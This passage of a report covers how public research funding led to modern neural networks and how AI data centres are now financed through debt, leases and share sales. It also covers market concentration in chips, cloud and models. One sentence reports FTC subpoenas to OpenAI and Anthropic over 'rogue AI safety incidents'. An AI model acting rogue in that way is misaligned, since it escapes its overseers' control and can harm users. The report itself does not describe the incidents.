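| Graphics chips | ARPA support for university research | Nvidia and its competitors | On sale to anyone |
| Nvidia's programming tools | DARPA support for a Stanford forerunner | Nvidia | Free, but only for Nvidia's chips |

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built with Navy support in the late 1950s, could adjust only one layer of weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a single layer could learn, and most AI researchers turned to other methods.

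Backpropagation solved the problem of training several layers. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a middle unit, then through a weight of 0.4 to the output. The output is 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.8. The method passes this error back through the second weight, so the middle unit's share is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Each weight then changes by the product of the step size, the error at the unit it leads to and the signal that entered it. With a step size of 0.5, the second weight rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.6, and the first by 0.5 × 0.32 × 1 to 0.66. The output is now about 0.4, closer to 1. Real networks do this for millions of weights, over many examples, with a further calculation inside each unit.

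The best-known early account of backpropagation is *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985). The paper acknowledges a contract with the Office of Naval Research and grants from the System Development Foundation, and notes that David Parker and Yann LeCun had worked out similar methods. The Navy's money came from its personnel and training programme, which supported research into how people learn. The Golden Goose Award, which honours federally funded research, also credits the National Science Foundation with funding earlier work by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. The sums were small. One award listed in *McClelland VITA* was $96,000 over three years for a study of reading.

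The System Development Foundation was formally private, but its money derived from government contracts. The System Development Corporation had grown by writing software for the Air Force, and when it became a commercial company in 1969, the new foundation received its shares. According to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993*, the aim was to return to taxpayers what government contracts had put into the company. Officials valued the company at $8 million. Its later sale brought the foundation more than $60 million, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982).

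LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, and AT&T paid for the work that turned backpropagation into a product. His group used networks that apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so they can recognise a shape wherever it appears. The group trained them on handwritten digits from envelopes that the US Postal Service had collected, and by the mid-1990s banks were using the networks to read cheques. AT&T published the research in full, as was its custom, but the patent meant that commercial users could not simply copy it.

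By 2000 few researchers were still working on neural networks. According to CIFAR (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, as CIFAR was then called, to start a programme on them in 2004. LeCun also became a member. The institute, which had helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987, mostly paid for people at different universities to meet and work together. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* describes its programmes as funded mainly by the federal and provincial governments for five years at a time, with further money from individuals, companies and foundations.

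The programme cannot have cost much, because the institute's core work in all fields had a budget of about C$21 million a year in the more recent period that ISED (2022), Canada's industry department, evaluated. Government funding for the institute was still not secure. In 2019, soon after Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award, Ontario cancelled the last C$16 million of a C$20 million agreement with the institute, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019).

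**ImageNet.** Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began ImageNet in 2007 to give computer vision programs far more examples to learn from. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that American agencies had funded, collected pictures from the web and paid thousands of online workers to label them. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet acknowledged a National Science Foundation grant alongside grants from Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo. Li has said that reviewers turned down her applications for federal money to build it. ImageNet is therefore the most mixed of the four cases and a poor example of far-sighted public planning.

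**Graphics chips.** ARPA paid for much of the early research on computer graphics, including a programme at the University of Utah. Jim Clark, a graduate of the programme, founded the graphics company Silicon Graphics and later Netscape. Companies paid for nearly all the later development of computer graphics. Nvidia, founded in 1993 with venture capital, designed its chips for video games, which need the same simple calculation done for huge numbers of points at once. The chips also suit neural networks, which need much the same kind of calculation.

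Programmers at first had to express other problems as graphics tasks to run them on graphics chips. At Stanford, Ian Buck and his colleagues wrote a language called Brook that removed this need, with support from DARPA and chip companies. Nvidia hired Buck and in 2007 released its own tools, CUDA, at its own expense and well before there was much demand.

In 2012 Hinton and two students at Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a neural network on ImageNet pictures. The network's error rate in that year's ImageNet competition was about 15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for other systems.

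### What others could use

Hinton's group did not need permission to use the training method or the pictures. The National Research Council considers open publication and trained people among the main benefits of funding university research. Since 1973 federal agencies had supplied about 70 per cent of the funding for university computer science in the United States. The number of doctorates awarded each year rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995.

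In the late 1970s a university group that wanted to make its own chip had to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a whole production run. From 1980 a DARPA-funded service called MOSIS put many groups' designs on the same silicon wafers, so each paid 5 to 10 per cent of the cost.

Open research could still lead to a closed product. Between 2003 and 2008 DARPA funded a project on software assistants at 25 institutions. Some of the researchers started a company, released an assistant called Siri in February 2010 and sold the company to Apple ten weeks later. Apple then made Siri a feature of its own phones.

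DARPA introduced shared tests for speech in the 1980s, and ImageNet's competition resembled them. Everyone could see which method had won, and competitors adopted it within a year or so. The National Research Council thinks this may have narrowed the range of ideas people tried. Neural networks had survived the 1970s and 1980s partly because their supporters could turn to psychologists, the Navy's training office and an unusual foundation instead of depending on DARPA's main AI budget.

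## Private capital in AI since 2012

Within months of winning the ImageNet competition, Hinton and his two students set up a company with no products and auctioned it. Google outbid Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a London start-up called DeepMind, paying $44 million, or nearly $15 million a researcher. In December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to run a new laboratory, and a month later Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. Universities could not match such offers. In 2015 Uber, which wanted driverless taxis, hired about forty people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon.

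The companies recruited researchers whose training governments had largely paid for, and in the early years mostly let them keep publishing. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and rivals such as OpenAI built on it.

Many of these researchers later left to start companies, and venture capital funded their first years. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, raised $124 million in its first round. In September 2025 it raised $13 billion, about a hundred times as much, in a round that included asset managers and sovereign wealth funds as well as venture firms.

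### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI had the same problem raising money earlier, and as a charity it had fewer ways to do so. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, of which donors eventually gave about $130 million. By 2019 its managers thought they would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its non-profit's control, with a limit on what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive up to a hundred times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and a reported $10 billion more in January 2023.

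New investors wanted ordinary shares. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure, which included ending the non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and charity campaigners objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into it, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a social purpose against profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and held about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

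OpenAI's non-profit came out of the restructuring with a stake worth about $130 billion, a thousand times what its donors had given. But it gave up most of what it would have received if the company became very successful. Under the old terms, nearly all the profit would have gone to the non-profit once investors reached the caps on their returns. It now gets roughly a quarter, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

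### Investors that are also suppliers

Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider, so part of its investment came back as payment for computing. Other companies copied the arrangement. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud supplier. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips.

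A cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. If the service costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and it also owns the shares, though no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the developer finds customers, the cloud company has bought a valuable stake cheaply. If it doesn't, the cloud company has given away service that cost it $6 billion, and its reported revenue made demand look stronger than it was. Telephone equipment makers did something similar in the fibre boom when they lent money to the carriers that bought from them.

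Less AI investment is circular in this sense than the headlines suggest. *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai), cites a Bank for International Settlements study of deals between 2021 and 2025. Firms in the AI supply chain received 55 per cent of their investment from other firms in the chain, and 46 per cent of that money passed between firms that already traded with each other. So about a quarter of the total came from a supplier or a customer.

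The larger worry is that several companies' plans depend on one company's promises. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) bases part of its forecast of Amazon's spending on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. If either developer fell short, Amazon would lose a customer just as its shares in that customer lost value.

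### What a data centre costs

Language models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power and more text, as OpenAI's researchers showed in 2020. Developers therefore kept buying more computing power for training, and they need still more to answer users' questions.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, adds up the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes use. The building costs $2.2 billion, substations and grid connections $0.4 billion, and equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. That is about 140 times what the National Science Foundation spent on the NSFNET backbone, before adjusting for inflation.

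The equipment is expensive because the building holds so much of it. Cooling and other overheads take about 33 of the 200 megawatts, leaving 167 for the computers. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack of ordinary servers, so the campus can power some 1,170 Nvidia racks. At about $4 million each, these cost $4.7 billion, and networking, storage and other hardware make up the rest.

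### From profits to borrowing

The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at first paid for these campuses out of profits. Wachter and Wachter collected figures for the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), mostly from company filings.

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
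| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. No company had given a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that column from contracts and other disclosures. Van Nieuwerburgh's totals for the same companies are somewhat higher, at more than $400 billion for 2025 and more than $800 billion for 2026. Part of the gap is probably because Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end mid-year and spending is rising so fast.

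In 2026, by his figures, the five companies' capital expenditure exceeds the cash from their operations for the first time. The New York Fed (2026) dates the change to late 2025 and writes that until then the companies' reliance on retained earnings had insulated the boom from credit markets. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes the same move from cash flows to debt. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

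Much of the borrowing now takes place outside the companies' own accounts, as it did for Meta's Hyperion data centre. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) describes the deal. Meta first owned the whole project, which will have about two gigawatts of capacity. It then sold 80 per cent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm (one that lends investors' money directly to companies), for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion.

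Meta will rent the campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the campus then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. This gives lenders nearly as much security as a twenty-year lease. Accounting rules count only obligations that are at least 70 per cent likely. Meta will certainly either renew or face the guarantee, but neither is likely enough by itself, so it does not have to record either yet. The loan's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, which adds over $5 billion during the loan's life. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it as a software company and might pay less for its shares if it had a lot of debt and buildings.

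At his prices, the building and power supply for two gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, close to the $30 billion loan for Hyperion. The loan therefore seems to cover little else, and the chips would cost Meta roughly another $56 billion.

The rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. In an October 2026 interview for Brookings (published in Chinese by Xu Chao in *史上最大投资潮！*), Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion in debt issued through structures like Hyperion's, with banks holding $700 billion to $800 billion of it.

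Lenders have also begun to accept chips as collateral. According to Yicai, four financial firms announced a $63 billion arrangement in October 2026 in which a new company would buy chips and network equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of any fall in the equipment's value. Anthropic avoids a huge purchase, and the lenders depend on Anthropic's rent payments and the price of used chips.

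### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, breaking the record for an initial public offering that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026), so the new shareholders bought only about 5 per cent of it. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

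Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and briefly rose to a price that valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed just above $97, 17 per cent above the IPO price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million.

At these prices, even the largest share sale in history would pay for only about two gigawatts of fully equipped data centres, roughly the capacity of Hyperion alone.

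### The $10.3 trillion estimate

Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper estimates that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres, their power supply and their equipment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of national output a year. The estimate starts from announced projects. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), he assumes that developers will finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 117 afterwards, and abandon the other 227, more than two-fifths of the total.

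The first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion at $41 billion each. The rest comes from his assumption that costs rise 4 per cent a year, and from early spending on campuses that open after 2032.

His comparisons with earlier American investment booms come from the paper and the October interview.

| Boom | Average annual investment as a share of US output |
|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |
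| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| Canals | 0.7% |
| Electrification | 0.5% |

The historical shares are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gave only 2.8 per cent of output a year for AI. It gave 2.4 per cent for railways, 1.6 for highways, 1.1 for electrification and 0.8 for telecoms. He says the older figures do not all measure the same thing. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI figure includes chips. Counting only buildings and power supply, about a third of the total, AI would take around 1.2 per cent of output a year, between telecoms and highways. Railway investment exceeded 4 per cent in some years.

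Most of the projected spending has yet to happen. Wachter and Wachter put the five hyperscalers' spending at 1.2 per cent of output in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated in August that AI investment inside the United States would reach 1.8 per cent in 2026. If those two figures are roughly comparable with Van Nieuwerburgh's, spending would have to average about 4.3 per cent over the remaining six years to reach his total. Electricity shortages could prevent that, since several regions already have long queues for grid connections. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that even if the economy grew by 4 per cent a year after inflation, spending would still average about 3 per cent of output.

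His interviewer, Aaron Klein of Brookings, thought the paper kept the cost of a campus almost unchanged over the period, and asked how that fitted with computing getting steadily cheaper. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that the cost rises each year in his figures, and that he measures data centres by the electricity they draw. Better chips do more work per watt, but AI developers respond by training larger models, and users ask for more. A data-centre developer had told him that the queue of possible uses was twelve miles long. Demand on that scale is plausible on the evidence so far, though data-centre developers have an interest in saying so.

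The economics of an AI campus depend most on how long its equipment stays useful. The $5.6 billion of equipment in a 200-megawatt campus costs about $0.9 billion a year if it stays useful for six years, but nearly $1.9 billion a year if better chips make it uncompetitive after three. The building and power supply, spread over 25 years, cost only about $0.1 billion a year. Older chips can still do less demanding work at lower prices, so their useful life is uncertain, and lenders who accept chips as security are betting on how long they will last. A bust would leave less behind than the fibre bust did, because the conduits laid around 2000 stayed usable for decades, while two-thirds of the money in an AI campus goes on equipment that will probably be obsolete within ten years.

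### How much growth would justify the spending?

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn the expected return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion when he wrote, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent a year, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the growth needed, because Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI. Gartner, a research firm, estimates that American AI data centres need a cumulative $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and return 12 per cent, but will get less than $3.6 trillion.

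Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers spend until the last dollar just pays for itself, and then ask what rise in productivity would justify that spending. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to the productivity of its AI business.

In a simplified version of the calculation, a quarter of the AI companies' capital wears out each year, and the $155 billion they spent in 2022 just replaced it, so their capital that year was worth $620 billion. If they spend $1,090 billion in a year, they will have that plus the $465 billion left from before, or $1,555 billion. That is about two and a half times as much capital, so they must expect AI to become about two and a half times as productive. The full calculation gives 2.7.

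A rise of that size would by itself add about 5 percentage points in total to American economic growth by 2030. Forecasts of still higher spending suggest that companies also see a chance of further jumps, so the model adds two years in which another jump of the same size has a 50 per cent chance. The extra growth then ranges from 5 to 58 points according to the paper's abstract, though its introduction gives about 40 for the top case. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who based his estimate on which tasks AI could do, had expected it to raise productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

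The estimate is reliable only if the companies' judgement is sound. The same reasoning applied to the telephone carriers of 1999 would have implied a large rise in demand for data, because the carriers expected one. Companies may also spend more than they expect the industry as a whole to earn back because each fears falling behind, the kind of racing that the National Research Council described. The model also assumes that firms with good projects can always raise money, which the new reliance on debt puts in doubt.

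Even if AI raises productivity, the companies that develop it may also fail to profit from the gains. According to OECD research cited by Yicai, the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer whose prices fall that far must sell nearly five times as much to keep its revenue level. Users save money, but the developer cannot use those savings to repay its lenders.

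### Autumn 2026

Investors became less willing to assume that the revenue would come. In October OpenAI cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell so far that they yielded about 16 per cent. On 30 October the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative, forecasting that its operations would fall $71 billion short of covering its investment in 2027. American stock indexes also hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, according to Stan.

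The companies with the least money of their own are the most exposed. Nscale, which builds data centres, had signed a contract to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing. In its September filing for a stock listing, Nscale disclosed that it did not yet have binding commitments for the money it needed to fulfil the contract. Barclays was exploring insurance on more than $10 billion of AI loans so that it could keep lending.

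Economists disagree about how far a crash would spread. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, considered a $10 trillion fall in share values, which relative to the economy would be about half the loss of wealth in the housing and stock-market crash of 2006 to 2009. Households cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose on shares, so spending would fall by about $200 billion. They cut it by at least twice as much for each dollar they lose on housing. Bivens also thinks the financing of AI is less fragile than that of the housing bubble.

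Van Nieuwerburgh agrees that the funds that collapsed in 2008 had paid for long mortgages with short-term loans, whereas Hyperion's lenders are committed until 2049 and the project has a strong tenant. But its rent is expected to be only about 15 per cent above its debt payments, so a fall in rent of more than about 13 per cent would leave it short unless Meta made up the difference. He considers it too early to call AI debt a danger to the whole financial system, but he worries that nobody can yet trace who would bear the losses. It is therefore unclear whether a crash would resemble 2001, when shareholders took most of the damage, or 2008, when the banks did.

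## Competition and access in privately funded AI

Investors will earn back what they have put into AI only if the companies they funded can keep charging more than their costs. That depends largely on how many rivals each company faces, which varies widely between the layers of the industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

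| Layer or input | Largest supplier's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators, the main chips in AI data centres | Nvidia, 86% | About 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One of three makers, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, 29% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% | 1,149 |

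Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, so the figure here is Nvidia's share squared. The cloud index matches the sum of the squared shares of the three largest companies in late 2025 (29, 20 and 13 per cent), and smaller providers would add a little.

### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's share run from about 60 per cent of AI computing power to about 90 per cent of the accelerator market. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives the lower figure and Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) the higher. The research group Epoch AI also puts Nvidia a little above 60 per cent, and its count includes the chips that Google designs for its own use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, three-quarters of it on its own chips. Those chips therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total, and a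 count of accelerators on the open market would miss most of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates chips by their maximum speed on paper, and says that most of its estimates could be wrong by about half in either direction.

Nvidia charges the prices of a company with few close rivals. Huxiu reports that a top chip sells for about $30,000 and that Nvidia's profit margin is 75 per cent, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's. If that margin applies to the chip, it costs about $7,500 to make. A supplier with the same costs and the competitor's margin of about 55 per cent would charge about $16,700.

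A rival chip maker has to draw programmers away from Nvidia's CUDA tools and get access to factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90 per cent of the packaging that joins an accelerator's processor to its memory, and Nvidia has secured advanced production capacity there through a long partnership.

Even so, the margin has attracted competitors. Huxiu counts about 150 young companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, though that includes ordinary server processors. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to other companies. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD was already winning over customers before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn of 2026. But Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens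 grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, found that Nvidia was extending its lead from training models to running them for users, the work many of the new firms designed their chips to do.

Akimitsu thinks the debate about competition in AI concentrates on the wrong layer, since the most concentrated markets are the ones that supply the chip makers. The main danger there is a loss of supply. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost raises that cost by only 1 per cent, but losing the input can halt production. China banned exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips, to the United States in 2024, when it produced nearly all the world's supply. Akimitsu overstates the limits of antitrust law in saying that it cannot reach these markets because the suppliers are abroad, since American law can apply to foreign companies that sell in the United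 States. A better reason to think antitrust law cannot help is that ASML did nothing illegal by being the only company to make its machine work.

### Cloud data centres

Amazon had 28 per cent of the cloud market in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 15 per cent, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. These shares add up to 63 per cent, but the article gives a combined share of 67. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the three companies' combined share rose from 61 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They do take customers from each other. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three points in the year to the third quarter and Amazon lost three.

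New companies can enter the cloud market, but they remain small. Anthropic and SpaceX both joined the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave reached the top ten within two years of starting almost from nothing. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was then just over $1.5 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of the market. The cost of a large campus and the difficulty of getting electricity keep most newcomers out. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

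Chip ownership is more concentrated than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on them, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has also used Colossus 1, a data centre that Epoch AI lists as belonging to SpaceX's AI business, which sells a competing model. But the five model developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, Epoch AI writes, because cloud companies also use their chips to serve other customers and for tasks such as choosing which posts to show people.

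### Frontier models

The index of 1,149 for frontier models is equivalent to about nine firms of equal size. Akimitsu took it from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. Its users are the ones most likely to shop around, and the index leaves out ChatGPT's subscribers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably makes the market look more competitive than it is.

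*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a market concentration index of 2,086 for early 2026, equivalent to about five equal firms, down from 4,558 three years earlier. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over that period, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent in 18 months. Du calls the current market moderately concentrated, using the old American threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated under the present threshold.

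Few AI developers may survive, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to train must recover $10 from each of 100 million customers, or $1 from each of a billion. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, cited by Akimitsu, argue that these economies of scale push the market towards concentration. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

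Growth in the computing power used for training makes it much cheaper to follow than to lead. Matching last year's largest training run takes roughly a fifth of the computing power of this year's largest, and less if methods have improved. This helps explain why many companies can produce a good model while only a few compete to have the best one. Du compares $340 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, and attributes the lower cost to DeepSeek's design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage because the DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments.

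### What has happened to prices

Developers usually sell their models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens. By February 2025 Google was charging $0.10 per million for a model that did better on most tests than GPT-4, which had cost $30 per million in 2023.

Du sorted models into price bands and found that prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest band and about every 1.6 years in the middle band. Prices in the most expensive band showed no steady decline because developers kept introducing new models at high prices. The halving times are rough, since time explains only about a fifth of the variation in prices even in the cheapest band.

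Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The OECD reports a fall of nearly 80 per cent in a little over two years, which means that prices halved about once a year. Part of the difference is probably that buyers who want a fixed level of ability can switch to whichever model is cheapest, while many customers keep paying for better ones.

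Cheaper tokens alone are weak evidence of competition, because even a monopolist would pass on some of a fall in its costs. DeepSeek's entry is better evidence. In May 2024 it offered a model at $0.14 per million tokens, and two months later OpenAI released a small model at $0.15. Early in 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a model that worked through problems step by step, while OpenAI charged $15 for its equivalent. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if such models were inherently expensive to run. That assumes DeepSeek made a profit at that price, but a 27-fold gap is hard to explain by cost alone.

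Open-weight models make it harder to keep prices high. Any cloud company can download one and sell access to it, so its price tends towards the cost of running it. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open-weight models will leave developers selling a commodity at cost while still paying for enormous data centres. Prices have fallen towards cost much more for abilities that models already had last year than for newer ones. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while free alternatives were widely available.

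### Applications

Entry is easiest in applications, the products that people and businesses use directly. A small firm can build a legal assistant or a coding tool on another company's model and pay only for the tokens it uses. There is no agreed count of such firms. In general chatbots, however, a few companies have most of the audience. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and Google about 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app.

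An application company's main supplier may also be its competitor. Windsurf made a popular coding tool that offered Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic sells a coding tool of its own. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf could switch to other models, but customers who wanted Claude had a reason to leave.

Control of distribution matters in AI as it did in search. In September 2025 the judge in the American case against Google barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini. That December the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Both actions address the kind of advantage Microsoft gained by bundling its browser with Windows.

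### Ownership ties and the regulators

A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to take customers from it. Suppose a cloud company holds 27 per cent of an AI developer, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. If it takes a customer from the developer and gains $100 in profit, it loses $27 through its stake. If it was also making $20 by renting the developer the computers to serve that customer, it loses that too and is only $53 better off.

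In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using information the agency had legally compelled the companies to provide. The investors had received shares or a part of the developers' revenue, some consultation rights and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other developers to obtain, make it expensive for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information that their rivals lacked.

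Regulators have done little to stop large technology companies' investments in AI developers, partly because merger law mainly concerns control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained control since. It also decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its merger powers. The European Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

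The British competition authority and the European Commission have since paid more attention to the cloud. The British authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British cloud market, and recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for them. The Commission opened a similar inquiry into both companies that November. This fits the argument in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) that a customer may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

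The FTC's recent inquiries into AI developers are about safety. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an industry-wide investigation of dangers to consumers. The agency began it earlier in 2026, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for records of safety incidents, Stanciuc reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

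The partnerships have become more numerous and less exclusive. OpenAI has promised to use Amazon's chips as well as Microsoft's cloud. After OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, Microsoft stopped giving OpenAI a share of the revenue when it serves OpenAI's models itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in Anthropic or promised to. A developer with several suppliers can bargain, which answers part of the FTC staff's concern, but each of those suppliers now has a stake in a company that competes with its other customers.

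### Four degrees of access

Companies can open a model to the public without giving up control of it, and most do so only partly.

| Form of access | What a user can do | What the company can still do |
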